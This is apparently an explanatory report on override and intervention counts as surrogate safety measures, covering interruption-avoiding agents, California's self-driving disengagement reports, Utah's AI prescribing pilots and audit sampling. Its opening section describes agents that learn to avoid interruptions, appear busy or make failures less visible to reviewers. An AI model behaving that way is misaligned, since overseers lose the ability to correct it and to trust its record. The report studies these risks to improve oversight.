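### Agents trained to avoid interruption

An agent that keeps learning can respond to interventions too. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a condition called safe interruptibility, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes as the goal of designing agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the formal version. While the agent learns, an interruption sometimes replaces its usual policy *π* (its rule for choosing actions) with another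 one, such as stopping:

$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\text{INT}} & \text{with probability } I\cdot\theta_t \\ \pi & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *I* determines whether the situation calls for an interruption, and *θ<sub>t</sub>*, which grows towards 1, is the probability that the agent obeys the interruption at time *t*. The agent is safely interruptible if it still eventually learns the policy that would be best without interruptions.

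Whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on how it is trained. In Q-learning, an action's estimated value depends on the best action that could follow it, so under certain conditions an interruption does not lower the value of the action before it. Policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, update the agent using what actually happened, including the interruption. An agent trained this way can learn to avoid being interrupted even if nobody intended it.

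Some robotics researchers deliberately train robots to avoid human intervention. *RLIF* (2023) uses people's decisions to intervene as the training signal. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalises the steps before a person takes over, the last one most heavily. This is reasonable if people step in exactly when the robot does something wrong, because the robot can then avoid intervention only by doing the task properly.

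Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied what happens when that assumption fails. They write the intervention rate of a policy as

$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\,[\phi(s,a)]$$

where *d* describes how often the policy takes each action *a* in each situation *s*, and *φ* is the probability that the supervisor then intervenes. If the supervisor stops every departure from what an expert would do, only the expert's policy has an intervention rate of zero. If the supervisor stops only one particular mistake, many policies reach zero, including useless ones.

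They demonstrated this with a simulated spacecraft whose supervisor stopped it when it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground, so it had few interventions but no longer attempted to land. A second method, which also kept the agent close to its earlier behaviour, taught it to land. The supervisors were computer programs, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen with human supervisors.

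Real people's interventions may also be a poor guide to which actions are bad. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot over 24 training runs. The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not they stepped in. They intervened mainly after the robot had made no progress for a while. An agent trained to avoid such interventions could learn merely to appear active, and supervisors who intervene this way could miss a coding agent that is working steadily towards a harmful change.

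Asking fewer questions can likewise lower the number of escalations without making the agent better. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Without a limit, the models asked an average of 2.84 optional questions per session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the burden on users, calculated from the number and quality of the questions, by 36% to 73%. But the models kept only 86% to 94% of their task score, so a company that counted only questions would have recorded a decline in performance as an improvement.

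Fewer questions can also be an improvement. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an image-generation assistant by rewarding it for finding out details that the user had left out. In a study with 76 people, the trained assistant asked fewer questions and produced images closer to what they wanted. Unlike a penalty on questions, which would have rewarded the assistant for staying silent, this training rewarded it for a good result.

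An agent can also lower its override count by making its failures less visible to reviewers, so a low count is weaker evidence that the agent rarely fails when the agent is harder to monitor.

Developers should be suspicious when overrides or questions fall but the agent completes no more of its tasks, or when users correct its finished work more often. They can test the agent on a frozen task set, a fixed collection of tasks that every release attempts from identical copies of the starting files and databases. They then score what each release completed and what it damaged by checking the files and databases instead of relying on the agent's own report. The simulated spacecraft would have failed such a test immediately. Developers must keep the tasks out of training, or the agent may improve only on those tasks.

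### Harder work as trust grows

People give a trusted agent harder work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m., and the engineer found three proposed code changes in the morning. At the healthcare company Garner Health, agents now carry out research-heavy stages of software development that a manager said weren't possible before auto mode. The override rate for March may therefore cover quite different work from the rate for May.

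In this invented example, a new release needs fewer overrides on both kinds of task, but engineers use it for more risky ones:

| | March, old release | May, new release |
|---|---|---|
| Routine sessions | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Overrides in routine sessions | 900 (10%) | 400 (8%) |
| Risky sessions | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Overrides in risky sessions | 300 (30%) | 1,200 (24%) |
| All overrides | 1,200 | 1,600 |

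Overrides rise by a third even though the agent has improved. Applying May's rates to March's mix of work gives 960 overrides, 20% fewer than in March, and compares the releases more fairly. The company still needs the unadjusted figures, because the larger number of risky sessions may be causing more harm.

The bias is more dangerous when nobody supervises the new work. If the 5,000 risky sessions in May had run unsupervised overnight, the log would have contained only 400 overrides, two thirds fewer than in March.

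Longer sessions and a growing share of work on live systems are early signs of this problem. The company should report overrides separately for each kind of task and use the frozen task set to compare releases on the same work. Reweighting can't help with work that nobody gave the agent before, such as overnight runs, so auditors should sample such work separately. As the old tasks become easy, the company can add a second frozen set, but it should keep running the first for a while to compare results across the switch.

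### When to validate again

Companies should validate the surrogate measure again whenever there is a change in who reviews actions, which actions reviewers see, how managers judge reviewers, how the agent learns from interventions or what work the agent does. They should also revalidate it periodically. If the share of users with rules that skip prompts kept growing at the rate Anthropic reported, it would rise by about 13 percentage points in three months, and a company that waited for an announced change would miss the increase.

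The easiest first step is to repeat the seeded test. With about 100 seeded failures before the change and 100 after, a company would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40%. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would require nearly 400 seeded failures in each test.

The company should then run the old and new arrangements side by side, with random assignment, measure both overrides and harm, and compare the result with its earlier line. In the example with twelve releases, a 25% fall in overrides predicted a change in harm between −59% and +55%. If harm doubled, which is outside that range, the company should stop using the line. A result inside such a wide range would only weakly support keeping the line, so the company should start a separate record for the new arrangement and audit harm directly until it has enough comparisons to fit a new one.

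## How regulators have used override counts

Regulators who use override counts face an extra difficulty because the companies they supervise do the counting. California collected these counts from self-driving companies for more than a decade, then dropped them in April 2026. Utah began using them in 2025 to help decide when an AI system may prescribe drugs without a doctor first approving each prescription.

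### California's disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its first rules for self-driving tests in 2014. Each year, companies with a testing permit had to report how many miles their cars had driven in self-driving mode, how often that mode had switched off (a "disengagement"), and why. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement counted only if the technology failed or if safety required somebody to switch it off.

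Companies interpreted this definition very differently. For 2016, Bosch reported more than 1,400 disengagements in 983 miles, while Waymo reported 124 in 635,868 miles. Harris's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* explains that Waymo's drivers took the wheel many thousands of times a year, but the company simulated what the car would have done and reported only the cases where that would have been unsafe. It calculated that the car would have hit something in nine of the reported cases. Tesla reported no disengagements for 2015 and 182 for 2016, nearly all in four cars over one long weekend, possibly during the filming of a promotional video.

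The press compared companies by miles per disengagement. Claims Journal gave the 2019 figures as 13,219 for Waymo, 12,221 for Cruise (a subsidiary of General Motors), about 1,700 for Zoox and 118 for Apple. Apple's figure had been about one mile the year before, but the company had also cut its test mileage significantly. A DMV spokesman warned that the reports "are not intended to compare one company with another". The warning was unlikely to stop the comparisons, because the reports were the only standardised measure of self-driving technology available to the American public.

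Some industry analysts ranked the companies quite differently. In early 2018, Navigant Research put General Motors and Cruise first, narrowly ahead of Waymo, and the partnership between Bosch and Mercedes-Benz's parent company third. Bosch's cars had just averaged one disengagement every 2.4 miles, and Mercedes-Benz's cars one every 1.3 miles. Bosch said its three cars in California were testing experimental systems in unusually difficult situations.

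### Cruise's crashes in 2017

Companies also had to report crashes, so readers could check one set of figures against the other. Bigelow (2018), in *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*, gives both for the year to November 2017:

| | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in self-driving mode | 352,545 | 131,676 |
| Disengagements | 63 | 105 |
| Miles per disengagement | 5,596 | 1,254 |
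| Crashes | 4 | 21 |
| Miles per crash | 88,136 | 6,270 |

Cruise drove 26% of the state's self-driving miles but had 21 of the 27 crashes. Per mile, it had about 4.5 times as many disengagements as Waymo and about 14 times as many crashes. At Waymo's ratio of crashes to disengagements, Cruise would have had about seven crashes with its 105 disengagements, a third of the actual number. Because Waymo had only four crashes, the 95% interval for this threefold difference runs from just over 1 to nearly 10.

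The trend was more misleading than the annual total. Cruise went from one disengagement every 395 miles in the first three months to one every 5,224 miles in the last three, which nearly matched Waymo's average for the year. But in September and October, two of those last three months, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements.

Cruise pointed out that it drove almost entirely in San Francisco, where traffic is harder, which could reasonably explain much of the difference. Many of the crashes were probably beyond a test driver's control, since 58% of the self-driving crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. The figures therefore don't prove that Cruise had worse software, but they do show that a disengagement didn't indicate the same crash risk in every company's reports.

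### What the companies objected to

In 2018 a Cruise spokesperson cited the company's low disengagement rate for November 2017 as one reason it was confident that it could safely deploy its cars in 2019. But in January 2020 Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, called it "a myth" that disengagements indicate whether a vehicle is ready for commercial use. Waymo also argued that the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities. Both companies had some of the best figures at the time, so their criticism wasn't just a reaction to poor results.

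Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving team and by then ran a rival company, Aurora, objected to the incentive that disengagement rates create. He told Claims Journal that if the public judges a company by its rate, test drivers may hesitate to switch the system on: "I don't know if I want to just engage at that moment".

Suppose a car drives 9,000 easy miles with a disengagement every 3,000 miles, and 1,000 hard miles with one every 100. That makes 13 disengagements in 10,000 miles, or one every 769. If the drivers keep the system off on the hard roads, they record 3 disengagements in 9,000 miles, or one every 3,000. The published figure almost quadruples, though the software is the same. Unlike a driver who is slow to take over, these drivers create no danger, but the company learns nothing about the roads where its car is weakest.

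Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving vehicles, replied that some of the industry's objections were valid but others came across as "disingenuous". He thought the companies were explaining their disengagements poorly, even though the rules required details such as weather, traffic and roadworks. He had a point, since the companies that complained about missing context could have supplied it. But better explanations would not have solved Urmson's problem, because companies don't report the moments when a driver decided to leave the system off.

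### The rules that replaced the reports

The California DMV ended disengagement reporting when it adopted the rules described in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, even a routine or precautionary one, which is much broader than the definition in the State Assembly's paper. Enforcing the narrower definition might have removed some of the noise, but companies would still have tested on different roads with different drivers.

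The DMV said "stakeholders" had asked for the change to avoid burdensome reports of routine deactivations. It doesn't name them, but the companies had to file the reports, which the leading companies had criticised for years.

| New report | What counts | Permits covered |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers after a system failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
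| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 m/s, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Collisions | Crashes, in the format that federal rules require | Testing and deployment |

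The wider collision reports are probably the biggest improvement, because they measure a target outcome directly instead of through a surrogate. The old rules required crash and disengagement reports only under testing permits, so they left out commercial passenger service, even though Waymo was providing over a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025.

Immobilisations also matter in themselves, because a stranded car can block an ambulance. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. According to the State Assembly's paper, the DMV had known of immobilisations only through news reports and social media.

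Hard braking is still a surrogate, presumably for rear-end collisions, but it doesn't depend on a person deciding to intervene. However, the measure doesn't capture cases where a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, and its 35 mph minimum excludes slower city streets.

The count of takeovers after a system failure is the closest replacement for the disengagement count, and it depends heavily on how the company classifies each takeover. Suppose a car doesn't react to a pedestrian and the test driver brakes. The company must report the takeover if it decides that the software malfunctioned, but not if it decides that the driver was being cautious, because the DMV explicitly wants to exclude "conservative safety practices". The count could also miss many takeovers that prevent crashes. In Waymo's replay of its own disengagements, nearly all the contacts involved another road user's mistake,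 and a car can handle such a mistake badly without any malfunction. Companies could make the new figure more credible by also publishing the total number of takeovers and letting outsiders review a random sample of those they left out.

Consumer advocates had defended the old reports. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, a California nonprofit, told Bigelow in 2018 that only California's rules let the public find out what companies were doing on public roads. Bigelow accepted that the numbers were flawed but thought they were perhaps the best evidence available. These are good reasons to publish data, and they apply equally to the new reports, but they are weaker reasons to treat disengagements as a measure of safety.

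The DMV seems to have made little use of override counts in enforcement. The State Assembly's paper describes action against only two companies, Pony.ai in 2021 and Cruise in 2023, both after a crash. A Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another vehicle knocked the person into its path, and Cruise was accused of misrepresenting the crash when it showed the video. At the time, the DMV could formally sanction a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. Under the new rules it can also restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours.

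Light vehicles must now complete 50,000 test miles at each stage before moving to the next. Driving that far without a crash would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a crash rate above about one every 16,700 miles. A company would have to drive more than five times as far without a crash to show that its crash rate was no higher than Waymo's in 2017. It must therefore rely on other evidence in its safety case, the structured argument for the vehicle's safety that the DMV also requires.

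### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah uses override counts to help decide how closely doctors must watch an AI system. A 2024 law created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree with a profession's regulator to suspend enforcement of particular rules for up to a year while a company tests its system. Four of these agreements cover prescribing. Doctronic renews prescriptions for common chronic conditions, Legion Health renews psychiatric drugs, and Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. The table leaves out the fourth company, August AI, because it had not begun its refill pilot by early October 2026.

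| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| Later review | 5–10% each month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |
| Agreement required to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

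Doctronic and Utah signed their contract in October 2025. The contract, which appears as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lists the rate of agreement between physicians and the system as a benchmark but sets no minimum. The thresholds for Legion come from a summary by the same office.

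Sources disagree about Nolla's stages. The table follows ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), which describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* instead describes weekly reviews followed by monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions, and adds that two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. It is also the source of the 95% threshold, which applies "across hundreds of cases". That is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients. The system must also never miss a hard stop, a rule that requires it to refuse or refer a patient, for example because of pregnancy.

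To advance, Nolla's system can have a disagreement rate of at most 5%. Legion's limit is just under 2% at first, then 1%. Doctronic's reviewers disagreed with 9% of the renewals its system recommended, so it would have failed either company's test. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, which would narrowly meet its 5% limit.

The state later tightened Doctronic's conditions. Each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before the state will consider moving it to the second stage. This makes sense, because 250 uneventful renewals of blood pressure tablets are little evidence of how well Doctronic would handle antidepressant renewals. The state also removed two drugs from the list, one of them flecainide, which had increased deaths in the CAST trial.

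An agreement threshold can be set higher than the rate at which doctors agree with each other. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides by Utah's AI office for the state's medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's system about as often as they agreed with each other. If psychiatric renewals are equally debatable, Legion's system must agree with doctors more often than doctors agree among themselves to meet its threshold. It could do this safely by escalating every difficult case, but it could also do it if the reviewers stopped reading carefully. The agreement rate would look the same either way, so the state should test the reviewers by planting errors in the cases they review.

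The office tells companies to treat an escalation as the system working correctly, and says it writes agreements so that nobody gains by escalating less. Doctronic's agreement doesn't fully fit this policy, because its benchmarks include the share of requests that the system approves, which the company could raise by escalating fewer cases.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. In their letter, they argued that each refill requires a new clinical decision, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

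The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the pilot was still in its first phase, and a physician was checking every renewal. That is a fair answer about the risk to patients at the time, but it doesn't address the objection to later phases, when the system will issue renewals before anyone checks them. The state also invited the board to examine rates of agreement and escalation, but these could easily miss the harm the board described, because the system and the reviewer also agree when both renew a drug that the patient should have stopped taking.

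After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements as worse than a minor-to-moderate risk. An analysis in JAMA Health Forum, summarised in TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, called for independent evaluation and public reporting of performance. The state has added third-party validation of Doctronic's data. The office's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), likewise lets office-approved auditors check Nolla's figures.

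### What 100 reviewed cases can rule out

Suppose physicians review Nolla's first 100 cases and override none of them. By the rule of three, the true override rate could still be as high as 3%. The failure rate could be higher again, because physicians miss some failures. If they catch a share *c* of them, the limit for failures is the limit for overrides divided by *c*:

| Reviewed cases with no override | Highest plausible override rate | Highest failure rate if physicians catch 60% | Highest failure rate if they catch 20% |
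|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 15% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

A catch rate of 20% is plausible, since inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about that often after seeing wrong advice. A second reviewer helps only by catching failures the first one misses. If each independently catches 60% of failures, together they catch 84%, and the upper limit on the failure rate after 100 cases with no overrides falls from 4.9% to 3.5%.

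None of these samples can rule out rare, severe harm. That may be acceptable for acne creams, because a wrong choice will usually cause little damage. But Doctronic's list includes blood thinners such as apixaban, and a mistake with these drugs can be fatal.

If the state applied the 95% threshold to 100 cases, Nolla's system could pass with up to five disagreements. With five, its true disagreement rate could be as high as 10%. A system with a true rate of 8% would pass 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 4% would fail 21% of the time. A stricter rule, requiring 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, would allow only one disagreement in 100 cases.

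Sampling in the last stage has a different weakness, which is that it can easily miss rare mistakes. If a system renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month, two of them wrongly, a physician who reviews a random 5% has only a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the mistakes. Over a year, the samples would give a useful estimate of how often common failures occur, but the state would have to learn about rare ones from pharmacists, complaints and hospitals.

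### Federal and European rules

Federal rules for self-driving cars focus on harm. The national road safety agency, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes, and they filed 927 such reports in twelve months, according to the State Assembly's paper. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override or stop high-risk systems and that providers report serious incidents, but it doesn't require anyone to report how often people use the override. A company's internal coding agent would usually fall outside both sets of rules, so a customer who wants override data from a developer should ask for it in the contract.

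Federal law may also affect Utah's pilots. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. Utah's AI office says the pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority. If the FDA did review such a system, it would have to decide whether agreement with physicians is good enough evidence that the system benefits patients, much as it does for any other surrogate.

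### Provisional permission for an agent

Utah's stages resemble accelerated drug approval, because a company gets limited permission on the strength of a surrogate while evidence about harm is still coming in. California's disengagement reports had less of this structure:

| | Accelerated drug approval | California, until 2026 | Doctronic's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | For example, tumour growth | Disengagements per mile | Agreement with physicians |
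| Evidence about harm | Usually a confirmatory trial | Crash reports | Reports of complaints and known harm |
| Time limit | Progress reports, but no automatic end | Two-year testing permits | 12 months unless the state extends it |
| Withdrawal | FDA procedure after a failed trial | Suspension or revocation | State can end it at any time |

Utah's time limit is better than the FDA's in one respect, because a company loses its exemption unless the state extends it. Makena stayed on the market for four years after its confirmatory trial failed. The main gap in Utah's approach is the lack of a confirmatory study. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of, but without such a study nobody will know whether patients would have suffered the same harm under ordinary care.

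A confirmatory study would randomly assign eligible patients to the AI system or to ordinary renewal by a physician, then compare serious drug reactions and hospital admissions. If 1% of patients have a serious reaction within six months under ordinary care, ruling out a doubling of that rate would take about 1,550 patients in each group (one-sided 2.5% significance, 80% power). Doctronic's first two phases include 1,250 patients in total, but a statewide service could probably recruit enough. The benchmarks for patient satisfaction and renewal speed that Doctronic's agreement adds in the third phase could not replace the study, because neither measures harm.

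An equivalent study of a coding agent would randomly choose which teams may let the agent run commands without approving each one, then compare data losses and restored backups between those teams and the rest. As the Makena case showed, the study should start before every team has that freedom.

The permission should then expire on a fixed date unless the study has shown an acceptable harm rate. Utah set a date, but Doctronic's agreement lets the company ask for an extension without stating what results would justify one. A company under commercial pressure will find it easier to refuse an extension if it has written down the required result beforehand.

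A withdrawal rule also needs a numerical threshold. Suppose a company accepts a failure rate of 1% and has experts audit 200 random actions a month. It could commit to restoring full review whenever they find six or more failures. If the true rate is 1%, this will happen by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate has risen to 4%, there is an 81% chance that a month's audit will reach the threshold, provided the experts recognise every failure. Severe harm should trigger full review at once, as in Nolla's pilot, where a severe adverse event pauses autonomous prescribing. The company must also keep enough trained reviewers to restore full review when required.
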